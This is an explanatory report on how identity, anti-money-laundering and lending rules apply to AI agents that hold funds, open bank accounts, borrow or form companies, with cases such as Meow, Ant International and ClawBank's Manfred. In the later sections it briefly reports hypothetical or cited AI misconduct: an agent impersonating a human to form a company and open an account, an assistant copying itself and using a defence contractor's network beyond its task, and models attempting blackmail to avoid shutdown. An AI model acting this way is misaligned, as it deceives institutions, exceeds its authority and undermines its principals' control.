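# Identity and credit rules for AI agents that hold funds and borrow

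## What it means for an AI agent to hold money or borrow

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal. For example, an agent can find a train ticket, pay for it and file the receipt, whereas a chatbot can only recommend one. The person or company an agent acts for is its principal, and the firm that supplies or operates it is its provider.

Software has moved money for decades through standing orders, subscriptions and trading programs, but a human fixed the payee, the amount or the rule beforehand. An agent starts from a looser instruction. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund staff note (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), gives the example of a buyer who tells an agent to get the latest book on some subject, from any platform, at the best price. The agent works out where and when to look and compares the sellers.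 A human still usually confirms the purchase, though the technology does not require this.

Software cannot own property or owe a debt in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union. People often write that AI agents "have" accounts or "take out" loans, but these phrases are shorthand. Their meaning depends on who legally owns the money and who can stop the agent from spending it.

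### Five ways to put money within an agent's reach

The crudest way to give an agent access to money is to hand over the principal's own login. The agent then uses the bank's website as the principal would. The money stays the principal's, in the form of a debt the bank owes them. The principal can stop the agent by changing the password, and the bank can block the account, but the bank may not know that an agent is using it. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), points out that an agent reaches a British firm with no verified identity, and the firm cannot tell it from an impersonator. The agent can also use everything the login gives access to, including savings and any overdraft.

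A restricted card or payment token limits how an agent can spend. A payment token stands in for a card number or other payment details, and the firm that issues it can restrict it to one shop, one sum or one week. Davidovic and Tourpe describe services in which the agent starts a payment by a method the user approved earlier, without receiving the underlying details. The principal can cancel the token without changing the account, and the card issuer can decline any single payment. A debit card payment uses the principal's own money, while a credit card payment uses the issuer's money, which the principal must repay later. An agent that shops with its principal's credit card is therefore already causing the principal to borrow.

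The principal can instead open a sub-account, a separate balance in the principal's name for the agent to spend from. The principal still owns the balance, and either the principal or the bank can freeze it. This caps losses, provided that the sub-account has no overdraft and cannot draw on the main account. The next section covers the accounts that banks and payment firms now sell for agents. *AgentBank* (Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version that runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Owners record limited grants of authority, called mandates, and the ledger's code enforces the spending caps. The agents spend claims on a shared pool of funds. In the paper's experiments, pooling left 52–77% less money idle than giving each agent its own wallet. The drawback is that agents depend on the pool, which has to keep enough in reserve for times when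 many of them spend at once.

A self-custodied wallet changes the position more sharply. A crypto wallet is essentially a secret key, a long number that lets its holder sign transfers on a blockchain. "Self-custodied" means no financial firm keeps the key. If the agent's software controls the key, the agent can pay anyone at any hour without a bank's consent. The wallet usually contains stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value against a currency, most often the dollar. The tokens still belong to some person or company, normally whoever funded the agent, but ownership may be hard to prove when the funder is anonymous or there are several funders.

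Stopping such an agent takes preparation. A principal who kept a copy of the key can move the tokens elsewhere. Developers can also write limits into the wallet, and Davidovic and Tourpe list limits on amounts, the pace of spending and who may receive money. Without these measures, almost nobody can step in before the tokens leave. Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, a law firm's overview, notes that the sender pushes a crypto payment out, whereas in a card payment the shop requests the money and the card's issuer can refuse. Issuers of the main stablecoins can freeze tokens at a given address, but somebody has to alert them first.

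Not every "agent wallet" fits this description. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that on many platforms the provider manages the wallets and tops them up from one central treasury. In that arrangement, the platform can cut the agent off, and the user is closer to a bank customer.

Finally, an agent may run a company's account. A company is a legal person, so it can own money, owe money and go to court in its own name. The company owns the balance, and its directors can remove the agent. The bank can also freeze the account, either on its own initiative or under a court order. This is the closest an agent comes to having its own money, particularly when humans have little to do with the business, a case discussed in its own section below.

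### What the rules are for and whom they bind

Three bodies of rules matter here. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a financial firm to identify each customer, verify that identity and understand what the customer wants the account for. They are part of the wider anti-money-laundering (AML) rules, which also require firms to monitor transactions, keep records and report suspicions to the authorities. Money laundering means passing the proceeds of crime through accounts and businesses to make the money look legitimate.

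These duties fall on banks, payment companies and, in most large jurisdictions, crypto exchanges. Ordinary customers don't have them, although laundering is a crime for anyone. No such firm holds the funds in a self-custodied wallet, so any checks happen when tokens enter or leave the wallet through an exchange or an issuer.

Lending rules impose duties on lenders, and they are strictest when the borrower is a consumer. The lender must disclose what the credit costs and may not discriminate unlawfully between applicants. For many kinds of loan, it must also make a creditworthiness assessment, which checks that the borrower can and is likely to repay. The aim is to keep people out of debts they cannot repay. Bank supervisors are also concerned with protecting depositors, whom bad loans can endanger. Companies that borrow get much less protection, on the theory that they can look after themselves.

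All three rest on the assumption, which rarely needed stating before, that each account and debt has a person or legal entity behind it whom others can question, sue or punish. A bank that finds a payment odd calls the customer to ask about it, and a bad enough answer leads to an investigation and perhaps a prosecution. A lender hands over money because a borrower who defaults can lose assets in court and will struggle to borrow again. These checks and penalties have little effect on software, because its operator can copy, rename or delete it, and deleting it does not repay the debt.

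This assumption appears in most payment regimes, which, according to Davidovic and Tourpe, require a payment order to trace back to an instruction from the account holder or "its legally recognized agent". In law, an agent is a person or company with authority to act for another, and an AI agent is neither a person nor a company. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), a law firm's record of a discussion, states that no legally recognised framework exists for delegating payment authority to an AI agent unless the agent has legal personality, which no AI agent currently has. An AI agent's payment can still bind its principal, because a court can treat the software as the principal's tool.

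The practical difficulty is timing. Under the UK's open-banking system, which lets outside apps reach a customer's bank account, a human has to click "approve". Mills observes that an agent may act days or weeks after its principal set the terms, and across several firms. Each firm then needs to know whether the agent's authority is still in force and covers this particular act. Payment companies have begun to sell checks on this called "know your agent", or KYA, an industry label and not a legal standard. In *'Know your agent'* (Gordon 2026), a report for *Fortune* magazine, Zhuoqun Bian of the Chinese firm Ant Digital Technologies lists what a bank should ask: "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?"

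### Arranging a loan and being the borrower

An agent can take part in borrowing in two ways. In the first, it arranges a loan for someone else. Suppose a bakery tells its agent to find £20,000 for a new oven. The agent compares lenders, fills in the forms and may accept an offer within limits the owner set. The lender assesses the bakery's accounts, pays the bakery and expects the bakery to repay it. If the agent accepted worse terms than it was allowed to, the bakery and the lender may dispute whether the deal binds the bakery, but both know that the bakery was meant to be the borrower.

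A few lenders have begun, on a small scale, to send stablecoins to an agent's wallet based on its payment history, expecting repayment from whatever the agent earns. They describe the agent as the borrower, but that description is legally incomplete. If the terms name a person or company as liable, that party is the borrower, and the agent's record is only evidence about it. If the terms name nobody, the lender depends on what it can take without a debtor's help. This could be collateral, meaning an asset it may keep if the loan goes unpaid, or a share of incoming payments that code diverts to it. The lender may also have a claim against whoever deployed the agent, if it can find them. Such a loan is closer to pawnbroking than to ordinary credit. A pawnbroker already holds the customer's item, so the customer's identity matters much less than it does to a lender without collateral.

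### How far adoption has gone

Davidovic and Tourpe called the use of agents in payments "early and still limited" in April 2026. The most careful measurement since then supports their assessment. It covers x402, a protocol for paying small sums over the web. When an agent requests a paid item, such as a piece of data, the server replies with a standard "Payment Required" code and its terms. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer stablecoins, and an intermediary called a facilitator submits it to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee.

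The system is meant for small payments. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) cites the standard US online card rate of the payment processor Stripe, which is 2.9% plus 30 cents. At that rate, an agent buying data for a tenth of a cent per request would pay a fixed fee of 300 times the price on each request.

Ling and colleagues examined every x402 payment they could identify on Base, the main blockchain for the protocol, between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026. They found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. They then traced who had funded the wallets and where the money went:

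| Type of payment | Share of the count |
|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet paying itself, or money circling in a closed loop | 21% |
| Internal: payer and payee in one linked group of wallets | 64% |
| Unattributed: possibly independent trade | 15% |

Internal payments are not necessarily dishonest, since some may be a platform's own bookkeeping, but they are not evidence of customers. At most $20.3 million in payments was not provably manufactured, and only $187,861 demonstrably reached an identified service. The true value of independent trade lies between these two figures, which differ by a factor of more than 100. There also appeared to be few sellers. About 25,000 services advertised on Base shared 811 distinct recipients, of whom 249 had ever earned at least $10.

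Even the genuine payments may not come from AI agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other authorised transfer of that type. The record doesn't show whether an AI model or a short script made the payment. Vendors' counts of active "agents" or "agent wallets" have the same weakness, because they often include simple trading bots that buy below one price, sell above another and have no AI model. Such a count is best read as an upper limit, sometimes far above the true number.

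Outside crypto, the numbers are bigger and harder to check. Mills reports that the Chinese payment service Alipay processed 120 million agent-initiated transactions in one week of February 2026, nearly as many as x402 on Base in nine months. The figure is in an unsourced footnote and doesn't show how much the agents decided for themselves. *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026), from the payments trade publication PYMNTS, repeats a claim by the head of an identity-checking company that agents were "driving" over $22 billion of online sales by Black Friday 2025. That may include sales where an agent suggested a product and a human paid. Shops can seldom tell what part an agent played. In PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Agent Advantage* (October 2026), 90% of merchants saw signs of AI shopping, but none of those selling through their own sites or apps could consistently follow an AI-driven visit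 to a completed purchase.

Surveys measure willingness rather than use. In an April 2026 poll of 5,026 British account holders for the Mills Review, 36% said they would use AI that assists with their finances, 30% would use AI that acts with permission, and 20% would let it act alone within goals they had set. PYMNTS Intelligence's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026), which a Visa company commissioned, surveyed 5,241 consumers in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. In that survey, 35% would give an agent access to their saved payment details, and 6% would grant it full autonomy. The wording probably explains part of the gap between 20% and 6%, since "within goals" sounds reassuring.

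The Federal Reserve's *2026 Diary of Consumer Payment Choice* (2026) reports that Americans made an average of 47 payments a month in 2025, about the same as the year before, and that each payment method's share held steady. The diary would not reveal payments an agent made with its principal's card, because it would count them as ordinary card payments.

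## Identifying the customer when an agent opens an account

Most agents that make payments use an account that their principal opened themselves. Since April 2026, a few firms have also let agents apply for accounts. The usual identification rules still apply. KPMG's *Your money, their agent*, a guide for financial firms, states that existing rules cover agents and advises firms to build accordingly.

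Know-your-customer (KYC) rules share a model in Recommendation 10 of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards. Under it, a financial firm must check the customer's identity against reliable, independent sources and keep the relationship under review. If the customer is a company, the firm must also look for the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls it. American banks have these duties under federal regulations, and British firms have them under the Money Laundering Regulations 2017. In the European Union, Regulation 2024/1624 will apply directly to firms from 10 July 2027, replacing national laws that vary between member states.

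### Who the customer is

Under the US regulations, a customer is a "person" that opens a new account. "Person" covers humans, companies, partnerships, trusts and other bodies that the law recognises, but not AI agents. A customer can also be an individual who opens an account for someone without legal capacity, such as a child, or for a group that is not a legal person, such as a civic club, according to *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026), an order from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). When a treasurer opens an account for a chess club, for example, the bank identifies the treasurer. This clause was not written with software in mind, but by the same reasoning, a human who opens an account for an agent would be the customer.

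When an agent fills in an account application for its principal, the principal is still the customer. The agent's provider becomes the customer only if it opens the account in its own name. Platforms that fund all their agents from one central treasury do this, and their bank may never learn the users' names.

In June 2026 FinCEN and the federal banking and credit union agencies proposed identification rules for stablecoin issuers that would leave a similar gap. Sanneh (2026) reported in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* that the duty would cover only services an issuer provides directly to consumers. The agencies provisionally rejected a "global" duty as unfeasible. Under the proposal, someone whose agent receives tokens from another wallet would not become the issuer's customer.

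Recommendation 10 also requires the firm to identify people who act for a customer and to check that they have the authority they claim. British and EU law both include this duty, which works well for a bookkeeper who opens an account for her employer. Software has no identity documents, so the sensible reading is that the firm should identify whoever gave the agent its access. Under the narrower US rule, a bank looks into the individuals with authority over a company's account only when it cannot verify the company by other means.

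The section on credentials covers checks on the agent itself, which are separate from identifying the customer. Hong Kong had begun to test checks on agents by August 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Hong Kong Tests ‘Know Your Agent’ Controls in Payment Workflows* (2026).

### What the bank collects and how it checks

Before opening an account, an American bank must obtain the customer's name, address and identification number and, for an individual, a date of birth. The federal text, eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, requires a taxpayer number from US customers but allows foreigners to give the number of a passport or similar document. A company must give a physical location. The EU regulation also requires an individual's place of birth and nationalities, and the names of a company's legal representatives.

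An agent with access to its principal's files can supply all this in seconds, probably with fewer typing errors than the principal, but it has no such details of its own. In *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), an essay in the compliance magazine ACAMS Today, Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network points out that agents have no formal way to acquire an official name and address. An honest application in the agent's own name would therefore fail at this step. If the application used stolen or invented details instead, it could continue, and the bank would have to catch the deception during verification.

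The bank's procedures must let it form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity" of the customer. The bank can examine documents, such as an unexpired passport or a company's articles of incorporation. It can also contact the customer, check the customer's details against a credit bureau or public database, or ask other banks for references. The procedures must also cover customers who never appear in person. Under the EU regulation, a firm can use identity documents, backed by independent sources where relevant, or an electronic ID that meets set security levels.

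Most of these methods check whether the details belong to a real person. They are less effective at checking whether that person knows about the application, which was rarely in doubt when customers filled in their own forms. Suppose a business owner gives an agent company papers and passport scans so that it can prepare a tax return. The agent could use the same documents to apply for an account, and every detail would match. A call to the owner would expose the problem, but an email might go to an inbox that the agent manages.

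A US bank may finish verifying a customer within "a reasonable time" after the account opens, and it sets the terms on which the customer may use the account in the meantime. This delay is riskier with an agent, which could make thousands of payments in the few days when a human might make a handful. The bank can avoid this risk by blocking outgoing payments until it finishes verification. If verification fails, the bank's procedures should cover when to refuse or close the account and when to report suspicion to the authorities.

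The bank must keep the customer's identifying details for five years after the account closes. It must also record which documents and methods it used to verify them and how it resolved any discrepancies. The rule does not require the bank to record who or what filled in the form, so an investigator who later opens the file may find no sign that an agent was involved.

### Finding the humans behind a company

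For a company, the bank must also identify the beneficial owners. eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* contains two tests, and a company normally has to answer both:

- **Ownership:** every individual who owns 25% or more of the company, directly or through other entities. At most four people can meet this test, and sometimes nobody does.
- **Control:** one individual with significant responsibility to control, manage or direct the company, such as its chief executive.

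Only the control test applies to nonprofit corporations. The rule exempts stock-market-listed companies and regulated banks, among others. It also exempts some loans, including equipment finance that the lender pays directly to the seller. If the bakery in the previous section borrowed for its oven that way, the lender would not have to identify the bakery's owners under this rule.

The information comes from "the individual opening the account", who certifies that it is accurate to the best of their knowledge. The bank may rely on it unless the bank knows of facts that cast doubt on it. According to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2018), the bank does not have to investigate the ownership structure independently. It may also accept a photocopy of an absent owner's driving licence, although the customer identification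 rule does not allow photocopies for individual customers.

An agent can draft the ownership statement, but the rule requires an individual, and therefore a human, to certify it. That person may have barely read it. Allowing institutions to rely on the statement and accept photocopied identification was reasonable when forging a licence took some skill and the person presenting it risked prosecution. These checks give much less protection against software that can produce a convincing image of a licence for an owner who doesn't exist.

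The EU regulation also sets its ownership threshold at 25% or more, and the European Commission may lower it to 15% for riskier kinds of company. The British threshold is more than 25%. The main difference is that the US rule always requires a bank to get a manager's name, even when the ownership is clear. Under FATF's standard and the EU regulation, a firm turns to senior managers only if it finds no owners and nobody who controls the company by other means.

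FATF's Recommendation 24 requires governments to make accurate, current information on company ownership available to the authorities, through a register or an equally efficient mechanism. EU firms will have to consult such registers and report discrepancies. In the United States, by contrast, FinCEN exempted domestically formed companies from reporting their owners in March 2025, and the final version of that change took effect on 14 August 2026 (NASCUS, *Treasury and FinCEN Proposed Rules, Comment Letters, and Summaries*). Sanneh (2026), in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*, described the result as the elimination of most US ownership reporting. For most American companies, a bank now has no federal ownership register against which to check the answers on its form.

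### Reviewing the customer later

Until 13 February 2026, an American bank had to identify a company's owners again each time the company opened an account, although it could reuse earlier information if the customer confirmed it. FinCEN now lets a bank identify the owners only when the company opens its first account, when the bank later learns facts that cast doubt on what it was told, and when the bank's own risk procedures require it.

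FinCEN proposed to make this permanent on 17 November 2026. The proposal would also confirm that banks may ask about immigration status and work authorisation. For a beneficial owner, banks could no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number (a tax number for people who cannot get a Social Security number) in place of a Social Security number. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), the changes would not extend beyond the beneficial-ownership requirements. None of the three changes concerns AI agents. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

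The relief makes sense for large companies that open accounts every week, but it also removes a step at which a human had to confirm ownership. If a company's agent opens ten more accounts at the same bank, federal rules no longer require the bank to confirm ownership again for each one. The bank still has to monitor the accounts, which a later section covers, and it may choose to ask anyway. KPMG lists the rapid opening of many accounts under one agent identity as a warning sign, but notes that the accounts are often spread across institutions. Each bank would then see only a small part of the pattern.

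The EU regulation is stricter on this point and requires firms to update their information on higher-risk customers at least once a year, and on all others at least every five years.

### A print shop applies through its agent

Larkspur Prints LLC, an invented company, wants to open its first business account at an American bank. Ana owns 55% of it, Ben owns 15%, and a holding company called Crane owns the remaining 30%. Ben and Dora each own half of Crane. Dora manages the shop. Ana tells her agent to open the account.

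The agent enters Larkspur's name, address and taxpayer number, and attaches the document that created the company. It then has to name the beneficial owners. To find indirect stakes, it multiplies the shares along each chain and adds up the results for each person, as FinCEN does in its own worked example:

| Person | Direct stake | Stake through Crane | Total | Whom the bank must identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
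| Ana | 55% | none | 55% | Yes, as an owner |
| Ben | 15% | half of 30% = 15% | 30% | Yes, as an owner |
| Dora | none | half of 30% = 15% | 15% | Yes, as the manager |

A careless agent might read Larkspur's list of members, see that Ana is the only human on it with 25% or more, and report her as the sole owner. The form would look complete, so the bank could accept it in good faith and never learn about Ben. Humans make this mistake too, but a single agent could repeat it for thousands of companies.

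Ana reads the form, corrects it if necessary and certifies it. The bank verifies Larkspur from its papers, and the three individuals from copies of their licences or from database checks. The bank should also know that an agent will pay Larkspur's suppliers, because payments at three in the morning would otherwise look suspicious. Under the EU regulation, Ana and Ben would still be the beneficial owners. Running the shop would not make Dora one, but the bank would record her name if she were Larkspur's legal representative.

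Now suppose that Larkspur had no human manager and that five people owned 20% each. Nobody would meet the ownership test. The control test requires an individual, so the agent could not name itself, however much of the business it ran. One of the five owners would have to agree to be named, or the bank could not complete its file. The next section deals with companies that have no human members.

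### Meow and Ant International

Meow, an American financial technology company, launched its service for agents in April 2026. Crawford (2026) wrote in Meow's launch post, *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account*, that a customer's agent can open a checking account, issue cards and send money. The agent also completes the KYC checks, according to Meow's description of the process, as relayed in the Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money*.

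Archetype's *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026) describes a first-hand test in which a member of a venture fund typed one prompt into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent read Meow's instructions, ran a start command and worked through the application until it reached the verification documents, which the human had to sign off. "Completing KYC" therefore seems to mean only that the agent enters the data. The customer is the business, and a human still vouches for the documents.

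Once the account is open, the agent can also do less than the slogan suggests. The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* reports that no human has to initiate any action, but also that agents cannot move money on their own by default. Both can be true if the agent prepares a payment and a human approves it. The Miami Herald article lists transfer limits, two-factor authentication and approval steps among the safeguards.

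When an agent opens an account through a fintech, the bank that holds the money must identify the customer. Meow calls itself a fintech, but Archetype describes its accounts as insured by the FDIC, the federal deposit insurer, and only a bank can hold insured deposits. Under eCFR, the bank may rely on another institution's checks only if that institution is federally regulated and has its own anti-money-laundering duties. A fintech that doesn't meet these conditions can still collect documents as the bank's contractor, but the bank is responsible for the result. Identity checks are also separate from credit checks. Meow issues corporate cards without a credit check, according to The Paypers' *Meow Technologies rolls out agentic banking platform for AI agents*, but this does not exempt anyone from identification.

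Ant International, a Singapore-based payments company, introduced its Account for Agent in September 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) describes it as a business account that an agent "can hold". Ant verifies which agent is using the account and monitors its activity in real time, and the business can intervene. Ant also promises to cover losses from certain agent errors (see the section on payment losses).

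Saying that an agent "holds" funds is misleading if it suggests that the agent owns them. Ant sells the account to merchants, and the business that can intervene is most likely the customer whose identity and owners Ant must verify. An additional check on the agent could show that a payment came from the merchant's own agent and not an impostor, but it cannot show who owns the merchant.

### When the human is false or missing

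Meow and Ant both start with a business that wants an account. Knobel goes further in his ACAMS Today essay and imagines companies from which humans gradually disappear. He describes six numbered cases, the fifth in two versions. The last column of the table below applies the account-opening rules to each.

| Knobel's case | Human behind it | What account opening would find |
|---|---|---|
| An artisan sells shoes without a company | The artisan | The artisan |
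| One individual owns and runs a company | The owner | The company and its owner |
| A second company owns the first | The owner of the second company | The owner, if the company discloses the chain |
| Offshore layers, trusts and corporate directors | An owner who is hiding | Possibly only a front man |
| AI designs the secrecy scheme, with forged or stolen identities | A human who benefits | An invented or unsuspecting person |
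| An agent told to design an appealing shoe decides to sell it, and impersonates a human to form a company and open an account | Someone who never asked for a company | An invented or unsuspecting person |
| A jurisdiction lets AI agents create companies | Possibly nobody | No individual to name |

The two impersonation cases look the same to a bank, and the law already covers both. The bank must verify identity, and a forged passport is a forgery whether a criminal or a program made it. The cases differ once the bank discovers the fraud. In the first, there is a criminal to prosecute, while in the second, the shoe designer's principal may not have known that the company existed. An agent could also hire a human to open the company in person. The bank would then verify a real individual who knows little about the business, much as it does with front men today.

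An applicant with no human behind it would fail even if it were honest, because it could not name an individual under the control test. Better passport checks would not help. Knobel suggests that companies without humans may already exist, since few countries publish ownership registers, but he gives no example and calls his essay exploratory.

He would require every company to have at least one human whom the law can hold liable. Countries could require this person to live there, or have a licensed professional confirm that the person exists. He would also suspend remote company formation until officials can reliably detect fake videos. That seems out of proportion to a risk with no documented case, given how many honest founders register online. Since November 2025, Britain has taken the milder step of requiring new company directors to verify their identity, which they can do online.

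Knobel also wants the human check repeated whenever a company changes hands, because an agent could otherwise buy a "shelf" company, one registered earlier and left unused. This is a stronger point, and it applies to American banks now. Suppose Ana and her partners sell Larkspur, including its account, and the buyer's agent keeps paying the same suppliers. Under FinCEN's February order, even opening another account would not by itself require the bank to ask who owns Larkspur. The bank would have to ask only if it learned of the sale or its own risk procedures called for a review.

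## Companies formed and run by AI agents

An AI agent is most likely to hold property through a company, which can own assets, sign contracts, borrow, sue and be sued while software does much of its work. A lender can contract with the company and a court can order it to pay, and neither has to decide the agent's legal status. The company's owners have limited liability, so they can normally lose only what they invested. This reduces their risk in letting an agent run the business but increases the risk to its creditors.

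In the United States, the most convenient form is the limited liability company (LLC). Its owners, called members, can write an operating agreement that leaves nearly every decision to software, whereas a Delaware corporation must have human directors. British law requires every company to have at least one human director.

### Bayern's empty company and LoPucki's warning

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that an LLC could end up with no human members. A human forms the company as its only member, adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a particular program decides, and then withdraws. The program is still not a legal person, but it controls one, and no human has a member's right to replace the program.

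The main obstacle is that state laws commonly dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period, such as 90 days. Bayern read this as a default rule, which the operating agreement could override. Matthew Scherer, an American lawyer, disagreed in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019). He thought courts were unlikely to treat a gap in the statutes as permission for something no legislature had intended.

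Scherer's objection is persuasive against a company with no members. It has less force against a company whose one remaining member never intervenes, an arrangement that gives the program almost the same freedom. John Nay, who founded the AI company Norm Ai, co-wrote a 2023 essay in *Science* on such companies. *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) summarises the essay as saying that nothing in several states' laws "clearly prevents" an agent from operating a company with no human in charge, which is a weaker claim than saying the law allows it. A memberless company would also fail the control test for an American bank account, though it could still use a self-custodied crypto wallet.

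Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted Bayern's legal analysis and found it alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that programs could lawfully control most types of company in most countries. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can avoid one jurisdiction's rules by moving to another. Because jurisdictions compete for registrations, LoPucki doubted that any could enforce a ban. He expected such companies to do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human to punish is most useful.

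LoPucki showed that the law allows these companies, but he did not show that anyone had built a successful one. Criminals can already hide behind front men, so removing the last human from a company may add less danger than he feared. A company without humans also needs computing power, customers and ways to pay, and the firms it relies on for these can cut it off. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, who is Delaware's Secretary of State, reach the opposite policy conclusion to LoPucki. They expect a ban to push agents offshore, and argue that a recognised legal form would give courts a defendant. Both are promoting a Delaware scheme that Nay's company is helping to develop.

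### What is known about Manfred

In the best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice, ClawBank, a small American project that builds financial tools for agents, announced on 1 May 2026 that its agent Manfred had formed a company. JBizNews names the company as Aineko LLC, registered in Ohio, and repeats ClawBank's claim that Manfred formed it without a direct instruction. Manfred reportedly also obtained a federal tax number and an insured bank account.

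At each step, however, the rules called for a person:

| Step | What ClawBank and press reports claim | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Registering the company | Manfred formed it | One or more "persons" must execute the founding articles, and whoever will receive legal papers for the company must accept that role in writing |
| Getting a tax number | Manfred completed the form online and got the number in seconds | The form must name a human "responsible party" who has a taxpayer number |
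| Opening the account | Manfred supplied the identifying information | The bank must verify the company and an individual who controls it |

The registration requirements come from the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1706.16 Articles of organization* (2021). The account of the tax form comes from *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post by the blockchain services company BlockEden.xyz. The bank's duties are those described in the previous section.

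The published accounts disagree about who signed the company's founding documents. According to BlockEden.xyz, no human did. Rentier Digital's *An AI Just Got a Bank Account*, another blog post, says ClawBank's founder, Justice Conder, signed as the company's "legal guarantor". Claw Times (2026), a news site about agents, reports that the method works if a human co-signs the initial filing. It also says the company "belongs to the agent itself", which cannot be right because software cannot own a company.

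The order of events is unclear too. BlockEden.xyz reports that the bank account was opened in the company's name after the tax number was issued. But JBizNews reports that Manfred had already claimed to have an account the month before, in a manifesto that predated the Ohio registration. If that account existed, it must have belonged to someone else, since the company did not exist yet.

None of these accounts reproduces the articles, the tax form or the bank's records, so the name of the responsible human is unconfirmed, though Conder is the most likely candidate. BlockEden.xyz points out that if ClawBank named him or another human on the tax form, that human is the controller on record. If it named nobody suitable, the form was inaccurate. The evidence suggests that software filled in most of the paperwork, which is a much smaller achievement than forming a company with no human behind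 it. In a statement emailed to the news site CoinDesk and quoted by Claw Times, Conder said that, to the company's knowledge, this was the first time an agent had "autonomously initiated and completed" the formation of its own corporation.

ClawBank later announced that its agents had also signed a contract. Unchained quotes Conder as saying that he gave them one goal, to find another legal entity and buy or sell something, and that they chose to trade a logo.

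Meow's walkthrough, *Form Your LLC in Claude*, shows more clearly what the human does. A founder asks Anthropic's Claude to form a Delaware LLC, and the agent asks for the type of company, the state, the name and the beneficial owner. The founder then proves his identity on his phone with a Social Security number, a driving licence and a selfie. Plaid, the service that checks his identity, sends the agent a token confirming the result without revealing these details. The walkthrough is Meow's own marketing, but it fits the account-opening rules much better than the Manfred story.

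### The A-corp proposal

*How to Count AIs*, a March 2026 paper by two law professors and a philosopher (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib), proposes a legal form for companies owned by humans and run by AI, called the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts, apply for loans and go to court in its own name.

The proposal starts from the difficulty of working out which AI did something. In its example, a homeowner lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later, federal agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the programs no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the change.

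The paper distinguishes two kinds of identity that the law would need here. "Thin" identity ties each act of an AI to a human principal, much as KYC rules tie a payment to a customer, so investigators would know whom to question. "Thick" identity picks out the AI actor itself, a lasting unit with stable and coherent goals. This is harder because many copies may share one set of goals, and copies of the same model may have different goals.

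Arbel and colleagues want both because they doubt that punishing humans will be enough. Agents make many decisions that no human reviews, and sometimes pursue goals that their principals do not share. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown. They want the law to penalise such an agent directly, but the penalty can change the agent's behaviour only if it falls on that agent and not on another. Their argument assumes that AI responds to incentives, not that it is conscious.

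#### How an A-corp would be governed

Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, which works like a company seal that is very hard to forge. The human owner would give it to a high-level AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other agents. One agent might be able to spend $500 on data, and another to sign supply contracts worth up to $5,000. An act without the certificate would not legally count as the A-corp's, so a stray copy of the manager could not sell the company's assets.

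A-corps would provide thin identity by making every valid act traceable to an A-corp, and every A-corp traceable to identifiable human owners. Those owners would be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. The proposal also includes a registry and legal mandates, because voluntary adoption is expected to be too low.

The certificate proves that an act was authorised, but not that the same AI is still in charge. A thief who obtained it could act for the A-corp until someone cancelled it. Tracing acts to an owner helps only if the owner is genuine, and the front men described in the previous section could own A-corps too.

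#### How assets are meant to make agents answerable

The authors' answer to the thick identity problem is more ambitious. They do not ask a regulator to decide which programs count as one agent. They expect property to sort this out, in roughly the following way:

1. Agents need resources, such as computing power, to achieve their goals.
2. The A-corp owns those resources, and only agents with its permission can use them.
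3. An agent that shares control with others whose goals differ may see them spend the resources on something else. It therefore has a reason to share only with agents that want the same things.
4. A-corps that share control carelessly waste their resources and tend to fail, while the more coherent ones survive.
5. Each surviving A-corp behaves like a single actor with something to lose. A damages award would set back its goals, so its agents try to avoid causing harm.

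This is an untested prediction about how a market would settle. The last step is the weakest, because it assumes that agents care about what the A-corp can do later. An agent whose task ends tonight loses little if a court takes the A-corp's money next year. The argument is more convincing for an agent that runs a business for years and needs to keep paying for its own computing.

### Owners who hide behind an underfunded company

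Under limited liability, an owner could give an agent $1,000 and a risky business, take out the profits and leave any victims to claim against an empty company. Human owners are therefore a weak safeguard if they have nothing at stake. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026), a paper on the history of legal personality, warns that giving AI legal personality could let people hide behind "synthetic fronts". In *Beyond Personhood*, Baeyaert (2025) makes a related point about moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the consequences. Developers have less reason to test their systems if they can blame a separate legal entity.

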